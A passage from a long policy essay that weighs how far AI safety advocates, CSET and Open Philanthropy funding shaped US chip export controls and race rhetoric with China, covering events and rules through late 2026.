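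The size of the lead the US could draw on during a pause depends on how it is measured. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not being a few months ahead in research. A pause would use up those months, but the US would still have the chips afterwards and could use them to run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its compute when American companies cannot, or export controls collapsing.

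Amodei's version is more diplomatic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes an "entente strategy", which he credits to a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND and calls his "current guess". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI for military superiority (the stick) and share the benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy (the carrot). More and more countries would join until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

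Dario Amodei's main worry in the part of *Machines of Loving Grace* that proposes an entente is AI-powered dictatorship, and he wants democracies to lead so that they can set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. People who share this worry have a reason to support the entente even if it does nothing for technical safety. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replies that the strategy is against American security interests regardless of one's ethics. He calls the contest a suicide race because he expects everyone to lose if anyone builds AGI before knowing how to control it. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard control is.

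Aschenbrenner has invested according to his views since 2024. Transformer reports that he started a hedge fund soon after publishing, and that by 2026 it managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He now profits from the build-out he called for, though this does not make his argument wrong.

Amodei still holds that democracies must lead in AI, but he now gives more weight to caution. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies yet move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In the autumn he proposed slowing the whole industry down, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In December, Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on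 one condition* (2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. The dangers he describes are the same whether or not a pause can be verified, so the policy he supports now depends on verification.

### Race talk without a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race, running one, and somebody winning it. They argue that the talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. It encourages a winner-takes-all attitude that leaves little room for careful thought about what AI should be for, and it can start a real race by convincing each side that the other is already running.

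International relations scholars would call that second danger a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and provoke a similar response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay from Current Affairs, criticises Amodei for never discussing it. Transformer gives a small example of how race talk can hurt safety advocates in the rival country. In July 2025 the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is a single remark relayed by an American researcher, but it comes from China, where the effect should be visible if it exists.

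In *How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, contrasts two ways of framing the stakes of advanced AI. The "caution" frame focuses on how everyone can avoid a disaster caused by haste or badly designed AI, while the "competition" frame focuses on who will end up in control. He thinks both matter, but he expects people to overrate competition because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an accident that nobody would benefit from. If he is right, an official who is warned about both AI accidents and China is more likely to act on the warning about China.

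Something like this may have happened in Washington. According to The Cairo Review, concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about China in particular. The next section considers how far advocates caused that shift. There is also evidence that officials can talk about a race without accepting the advocates' premises. Under the second Trump administration, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet officials went on talking about a race with China and redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology. They might well have used the same language if nobody had ever warned them about AGI.

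A related worry is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), calls an attention hazard. Pointing to a dangerous idea can increase risk even when the idea is already public, because someone who wants to do harm does not know which of many ideas are promising. The al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Similarly, an American warning that AGI will decide the balance of power shows Beijing which of many technologies Washington fears most.

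This hazard was probably greater in 2018 than it is today, because governments now know that AI matters. But warnings can still spread the more specific belief that coming second would be a catastrophe, and that belief causes much of the harm in the race models.

There is little experimental evidence on whether race framing changes minds. The most relevant study is a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018 and published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others also read a nationalist message about staying ahead, a warning that the race could lead to catastrophic accidents, or an appeal to common humanity. All respondents then rated a statement supporting more investment in military AI and another supporting cooperation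 with China.

Only the warning about accidents had a clear effect, lowering average agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist message had no clear effect. The 27% is the change in the average score, not the share of respondents who changed sides. The result is encouraging for advocates who stress shared danger. But even the control group read about an arms race, so the study cannot show how people react to hearing about a race for the first time. The participants were also members of the public who read only a few sentences, at a time when few of them had thought about the subject. Officials who get repeated briefings could react quite differently, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on them in Washington or Beijing.

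### The letter to Roosevelt

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of scientists warning a government about a rival's weapon. In the summer of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter said uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Einstein asked only for a contact between the government and the physicists, help with funding, and a supply of ore.

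Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a committee, which at first provided $6,000. The work stayed small until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and the full Manhattan Project began only in 1942. The letter started the work, but the British report may have mattered more.

The fear behind it was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission a few months earlier, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. The United States spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was one of the very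 few people who left the project for that reason. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and bombed Japan in August. Szilard had organised a petition against using the bombs without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. Einstein later said that he would not have acted if he had known the Germans would fail.

Two parts of this story apply well to AI. The first is that people who warn about a rival's secret programme often have poor evidence and a reason to assume the worst. Transformer cites a report that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The second is that, by the time the fear had gone, the project in the original story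 had staff, money and a new purpose, and the people who had asked for it could not stop it.

Other parts of the comparison fit AI poorly. When Einstein signed the letter, Europe was weeks from war and nobody could inspect German laboratories. Even a small chance of a Nazi bomb could justify the research, so the letter may have been a good decision based on a false belief. Today the United States and China trade, talk and use each other's published AI research, so each can see the other's progress better than Szilard could see Germany's, at least outside secret state programmes. An AI that escapes control also threatens the country that built it, whereas the bomb threatened mainly its targets, so both governments have a reason for restraint that Roosevelt and Hitler did not share.

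Einstein's letter was also private, and there is no sign that Germany reacted to it. We can learn from the case how a mistaken warning can start a project at home, but little about whether a public warning provokes the rival. The Soviet programme is better evidence on that question. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Szilard had campaigned to stop publication to keep the research from the Germans. Stalin approved a small programme, helped along by his spies, and made it a top priority only after Hiroshima.

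## How far safety advocates changed US policy

Some safety advocates consider the chip controls of October 2022 a great success of their work in Washington, and others consider them a serious mistake. Both views assume that the advocates made a difference. Checking this means estimating whether the controls would have come without the advocates and, if so, how much later and in what form. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt raises a similar question. The United States would probably have tried to build an atomic bomb even without the letter, because British scientists would still have reported in 1941 that one was feasible.

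### Credit and blame shrink together

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the chance of controls by the end of 2022 was 0.9 with the advocates and 0.6 without them. Now that the controls exist, the chance that the United States has them because of the advocates is

(0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9 = 1/3,

assuming that the advocacy turned nobody against the idea. The advocates are then answerable for about a third of what the controls did, both good and bad.

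Low influence is only a partial defence against the charge that the advocates fed a race, because it shrinks any net harm they did without turning it into a gain. If the controls do 30 units of good by slowing China down and 45 units of harm by making both sides race harder, the advocates' one-third share is 10 units of good and 15 of harm, a net loss of 5. If the chance of the controls being adopted without them had been 0.81, their share would be a tenth and the net loss would be 1.5.

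Advocacy can also do harm without changing any policy, since talk about a race may alarm Chinese officials even if US officials ignore it. Having less influence over policy doesn't reduce this harm. If the numbers above were swapped, the controls would do 45 units of good and 30 of harm. Suppose the talk itself adds 4 units of harm. With a third of the responsibility for the controls, the advocates would do 1 unit of net good (5 − 4). With a tenth, they would do 2.5 units of net harm (1.5 − 4). A think tank that talks a lot about China and changes few rules may therefore have a worse overall effect than an influential one.

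The timing of the chip export controls may have mattered as much as the decision to impose them. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), US officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to go into full production. Had the controls come a year later, Chinese developers might already have had large stocks of it. If the advocates only brought the controls forward by that year, they are responsible for the chips China did not get during it, and for bringing on a year sooner whatever the controls provoked.

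The form a policy takes also depends on who is involved. In 2023 US officials argued for months about which chips Nvidia could still sell to China. The Commerce Department proposed allowing one about as good as the A800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls, but the White House and three other agencies refused. That exception would have left the controls in place but made them much weaker.

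### The people behind the controls

The best evidence of the advocates' influence is the careers of a few people. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank launched with Open Philanthropy funding, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went on to advise the White House on technology.

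The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, gives a similar but more detailed account. Buchanan, Chhabra and their CSET colleague Saif Khan had co-written reports calling for tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China could buy. By 2021 all three and Matheny had joined the Biden administration. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to support it.

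Another route was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. Matheny was one of its commissioners. The commission's 2021 report recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, also moved into the administration. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions working on such policies.

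This is good evidence that a small network designed the controls, but weaker evidence that concern about AI safety produced them. Matheny's background links him to that concern, but McGuire came from a commission whose main subject was American power. The incoming team may also have hired these people because it already wanted what they proposed. They already had instructions during the transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. The plan then grew to cover AI chips themselves, and their own ideas seem most likely to have influenced that extension.

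### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy first granted CSET $55 million, then added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. The three grants total about $102 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its funding had passed $100 million.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET because it worried that officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that a single-minded pursuit of it could make accidents and arms races more likely. It hoped that CSET's advice would help. Its list of reservations included the risk that CSET would draw premature regulation to AI, but not the risk that it would feed a race. In September 2022, however, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that being "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed the largest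 lead it could get. This went further than the outside advice from the national security commission, which had asked only for a lead of at least two generations in advanced microelectronics. Several CSET alumni were on the government's staff at the time.

RAND, which Matheny has led since leaving the White House, got its money from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy too late to influence the first controls in October 2022, though the money may have influenced later rounds. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records one of $10.5 million that October. RAND's technology and security centre received a further $6 million some time after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy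 Center*. Good Ventures' notices for 2024 and 2025 list another $2.5 million each, bringing the five gifts to $27 million. Matheny was free to decide how to spend the money, and used it for policy training, research and, in 2025, a centre for China studies.

Open Philanthropy also paid to place people in government. It spent about $2.9 million on its own technology policy fellowship in January 2022. It was also the initial funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, including RAND. Most of its fellows know about AI or biotechnology. The placements show that fellows had access to policymaking, but not what they argued for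 or whether anyone listened.

To assess its grants, the foundation also has to estimate how much influence the network would have had without its money. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official and Buchanan already taught at Georgetown, so both might have advised a Democratic White House on AI even if CSET had never existed. Suppose the network is responsible for a third of the controls and would have had half as much influence without the foundation's money. The foundation is then responsible for about a sixth of the controls. As before, the discount applies equally to the benefit and the harm.

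### Reasons Washington already had

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which gave American hawks plenty of material for their arguments. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Soon afterwards, before CSET existed, a sponsored article in The Atlantic from the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race.

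In 2019 the first Trump administration stopped American companies from selling to the telecoms firm Huawei without a licence. This had little effect, because many companies argued that goods made abroad were not American exports. So in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends US control to goods made anywhere with American technology. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire told The Wire China that his commission had seen the "chokepoint" in the chip supply chain, but that the Trump administration had shown the government had the tools to use it.

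Biden needed little persuading. Although he wanted the controls to be narrow, four people who knew of his instructions said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in the wider economic and technological competition with China. Both parties in Congress strongly supported the controls, and Republicans asked for more. In August 2022 China held large military exercises in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. One former official said the exercises created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. Even The Cairo Review, which blames CSET alumni and Open Philanthropy's money for much of the policy, gives equal weight to the fashion for "choke point technologies" among officials, China's critics in Congress and Washington think tanks.

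In these circumstances, some new restrictions on Chinese chipmaking were very likely, but broad controls on AI chips as early as October 2022 were less so. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the October 2022 rules a decisive shift because they targeted the compute behind frontier AI, whereas earlier measures had targeted particular firms. A consultant quoted by The Wire China was surprised that the rules covered AI chips at all. The advocates therefore probably had more influence on the timing and form of the controls than on whether the United States restricted China's chip industry, though there isn't enough evidence to measure that influence precisely.

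More than one party can be counterfactually responsible for the same policy. If the controls needed both Sullivan's backing and a detailed plan that only the CSET group could write, they would have failed if either had been missing, so each was responsible for the whole effect. If hawks could have written an equally good plan, the group made no difference. Showing that hawks were powerful therefore does not absolve the advocates unless it can also be shown that somebody else would have done the advocates' work.

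### The companies' version of the race

Companies did much more than safety advocates to spread the story that the United States is in an AI race with China, which is a separate matter from the export controls. *When the Chips are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors that Transformer summarises, traces how technology companies have used the story since 2017 to ask for military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The timing does not prove that the warnings brought in the contracts, but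 the companies had an obvious reason to make them.

In 2017, while asking for government money, Altman claimed that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", an early example of this argument. CSET opened two years later, so AI companies did not need the think tank to teach them the argument.

Companies later used the race with China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful AI models, would let China take the lead. A group with funding from Meta made a similar case against state AI laws. Some safety advocates may have made this argument more persuasive by telling officials how much was at stake in beating China, though many of them wanted the rules it was used against.

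*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, and finds that industry witnesses often tied lightly regulated AI to American leadership and values. Several senators then made the same connection. Senators choose their witnesses and may already have agreed with them, so the order of speaking doesn't show who persuaded whom. The hearings also can't have caused the first chip controls, which came earlier.

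Company lobbying explains the controls poorly, because most of the companies with a lot to lose fought them. Three American makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. Nvidia's representatives called supporters of the controls dumb or uninformed in private meetings, according to five people who spoke to The Wire China. Anthropic was an exception and supported strict controls. If the story of an AI race with China had simply been a tool of the industry, Washington would have provided more subsidies and contracts but imposed weaker controls.

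Researchers disagree about who started the story of a US–China AI race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in an earlier paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, says that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he adds that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it directly. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on governments, which have come to treat AI as a security matter. On either account, safety advocates are a small part of the cause.

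The former Open Philanthropy funds both Transformer and the journalism centre where the article's writer works, and Transformer's editor is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The article discloses the funding. It names CSET, RAND and Horizon among the influences on Biden's team, even though these ties might tempt a writer to blame companies instead of the foundation's grantees. Its account of the key people also matches the interviews in The Wire China.

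### What lasted after January 2025

The change of president tested how much the advocates' influence depended on sympathetic officials. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which regulated sales of advanced chips worldwide so that China could not get them through other countries. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. In April Trump had fired David Feith, his own appointee to run technology policy at the National Security Council. His administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had played a key role in designing the Biden controls. The Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff.

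The AI Action Plan, in which the White House declared a race for global dominance in July 2025, mainly proposes to remove regulation, discourage states from writing their own AI laws, build AI infrastructure faster and have the government buy more AI, especially for the military. Its export control policy looks surprisingly like Biden's, since it keeps the existing controls and recommends new ones on components of chipmaking equipment.

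Nearly all the companies that submitted comments before the plan came out used China to support their requests. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentions the country more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar national-security language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also asked for strong tests of the security risks of AI systems and for strict chip controls, so companies used the same framing to support quite different requests.

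In practice, the administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then agreed in August to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. It also restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation during a trade dispute, and lifted those restrictions once China resumed some rare-earth exports. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the plan who left the government in August 2025, told The Wire China that it was a "nice lie" that the controls were meant to stop the Chinese military from using AI. In his view, they were about economic competition.

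The administration has since relaxed the rules further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and notes that the relaxation extends to Nvidia's H200 chip. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how a consensus that had put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals broke down as the administration turned to exporting American chips and models around the world.

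This record suggests that the advocates and their allies mattered. If a general wish to beat China had been enough to produce strict controls, an administration that talked constantly about beating China should have kept them without expert help. This is a reason to lower the 0.6 in the opening example, which would make the advocates responsible for more, but only a weak one, because the two administrations differed in other ways. Trump wanted a trade deal, and Nvidia's chief executive could take his case directly to him. A Biden administration without the CSET group would have faced different pressures and would still have had Sullivan.

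The advocates' influence on particular rules has proved fragile, while talk of a race has outlasted the influence of the people who feared AGI. If that talk does harm, a 2019 grant may now be doing less good and just as much harm as before. However, the companies and hawks who spread such talk would have continued anyway, so the funder is responsible for only a small part of the continuing harm.

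### Who should answer for the race

The safety community's argument about responsibility became heated in November 2024, when a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Some effective altruists were distraught because they thought their movement had contributed to the proposal. A critic of the movement told them they had no reason to be surprised. The critic said that the AI safety movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, and that some listeners were bound to ignore the danger and try to build it first.

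Others replied that the claim about AI's power seemed true, and that staying quiet would have achieved little because that power would become obvious anyway. Many people in the movement had kept quiet for fear of drawing attention to it. The whole community was also not responsible for Aschenbrenner's essays. He had learned from people in the movement, but they probably did not want him to encourage an arms race.

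Some effective altruists celebrated the export controls as a success of their policy work. Critics answer that anyone who claims credit for the controls must also accept responsibility for their effect on the US–China AI race. In the critics' view, the controls were a declaration of hostility that pushed the two economies apart and left each side with less to lose from an arms race. The critics are right that nobody can claim a third of the benefit and none of the harm, but that leaves open how large the harm is, or whether there is any.

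Supporters of the controls reply that an arms race means building up one's own weapons, whereas the controls held China back without doing much to speed up American AI. Some also remember CSET under Matheny as a moderating influence, because its researchers argued that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed. Critics still object that trying to keep overwhelming dominance over a rival may provoke it, even without extra spending at home.

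The underlying disagreement is about which outcome would be worst. One critic argued that encouraging a race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that AI is hard to control. This argument is not decisive for someone who thinks a future under Chinese AI would be as bad as losing control, and more than 5% likely. The critic thought it unreasonable to equate the two outcomes, since China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly having good experiences.

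The dispute also involves rumour. One rumour is that leading people around Open Philanthropy privately agreed with what *Situational Awareness* says about China. The person who repeated it gave it even odds of being true and urged great caution. Even if true, it would be evidence of what these people believed, not of whether they had changed any policy.

The diffusion rule prompted a more careful exchange. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (May 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the government was giving away its advantage in chips, and said that if it put winning the race first, it should at least try to "actually win it". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He thought safety advocates too often see a bad outcome as inevitable and then get annoyed with people who don't hurry towards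 it. Another reader defended the piece as a conditional argument, saying that Mowshowitz doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence soon but wanted to show people who do that their own goal required chip controls. A third commenter was glad to see Washington blunder if it delayed AGI by a few years, but conceded that keeping chips in Western hands might make a later ban easier to enforce.

The conditional argument is sound, and it may be the only way to persuade an official who has already decided to race. But the official can accept the conclusion and repeat it without the "if", which makes it indistinguishable from a hawk's argument.

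## Chip export controls

Safety advocates probably influenced the form of the chip controls more than the decision to restrict China's chip industry. Judging their work therefore means looking at how the rules affect China's supply of compute and its willingness to cooperate.

### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. The controls apply at several points in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Chinese factories cannot buy them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, needs a licence to make powerful AI chips for Chinese designers. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor from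 sitting idle. The best-known rules cover finished chips and the servers that contain them.

Whether a finished chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

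2,000 × 8 = 16,000.

The main threshold for data-centre chips is a total processing performance of 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, to stop companies avoiding the rules by selling many small chips instead of one big one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still license the sale of chips above the threshold, so a president can loosen the controls a great deal without changing the thresholds.

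### From October 2022 to December 2026

The first rules, issued in October 2022, required a licence for a chip only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which otherwise closely matched the restricted A100 and H100. A year later BIS dropped connection speed from the test, so both chips needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models.

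The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the halt three months later, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), BIS issued a rule in January 2026 that it would review such sales case by case.

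Few of these sales seem to have gone through. In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the trade news site Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had given up on them by mid-November. The company still sells less advanced chips in China.

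Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there could end up in China, and formally scraps most of the AI diffusion rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip analysts SemiAnalysis have counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that companies have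 delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

Congress may soon make the controls harder to reverse. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included one set of chip limits. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three measures to the final bill:

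- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules.

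None of these measures was law in early December, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure out of the previous year's bill.

### China's compute and China's models

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about an eighth, largely because they count different chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. In October 2026 the institute used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts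 smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Smuggling accounts for much of this compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records also suggest that the smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

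China's models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from its chip supply. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and late 2025, with an average of seven. Stanford's AI Index of April 2026 put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that an independent index ranked Kimi-K3 third in the world.

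The gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute would suggest. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind, but the measured lag is about a third of that. Chinese developers can read American research and, according to American officials, train their models on the outputs of American ones. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which doesn't improve their next model's benchmark scores. The compute gap may matter more for how many AI systems each country can run, which is Parrack's measure of the American advantage.

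It is uncertain how much of the compute gap is due to the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American firms even in a free market, but they would have bought more than they have. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese customers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips in 2024, although most were slowed-down versions. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that export policy could move the American advantage from 30 times China's compute to 1.7 times. Epoch's data on the lag between Chinese and American models can't provide a similar estimate, because they begin in 2023, after the first controls.

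### Spending the lead on safety

When BIS (2026) announced the newest US rule, which covers remote access, it gave national security as the reason and said that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology. It did not mention accidents or loss of control, or present the rule as a way to gain time for safety. Chatham House describes the purpose of the Chip Security Act as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of slowing down for safety.

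There is little sign that any developer has delayed a model since the first controls because China had fallen further behind. Companies sometimes hold a model back for testing and adjustment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023, but that wait began before the controls. American developers also compete with one another, and the controls don't give any of them a lead over the others.

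The size of the lead may not be what limits safety work. Alexander estimates that the safety rules under discussion in the United States would add only 1–2% to the cost of training. Strange Loop Canon objects that rules slow a company down by much more than their direct cost. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff but, in the author's view, puts far more than a 2.5% strain on the business. If the true slowdown were 20%, ten times Alexander's upper figure, developers would lose about ten weeks a year out of a lead of about thirty. At 2%, they would lose one week. The United States could therefore do much more safety work today without falling behind, and a few more months of lead would add little unless somebody wanted a long pause.

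Defenders can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that the US could use its lead to pause later. Amodei's autumn 2026 proposal would use that lead, but whether anyone does so depends on decisions that American governments and companies have not yet made.

### Faster Chinese chip production

The most common criticism of the controls is that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Meanwhile, Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's market share in China fell to less than 60%, and that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to buy domestic ones. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at only 8%.

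China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, five years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, about as much as the first two together. The controls may have made the third fund larger, but the spending was already rising. The controls probably had a clearer effect on customers. Companies such as Alibaba had preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to help Huawei improve its own.

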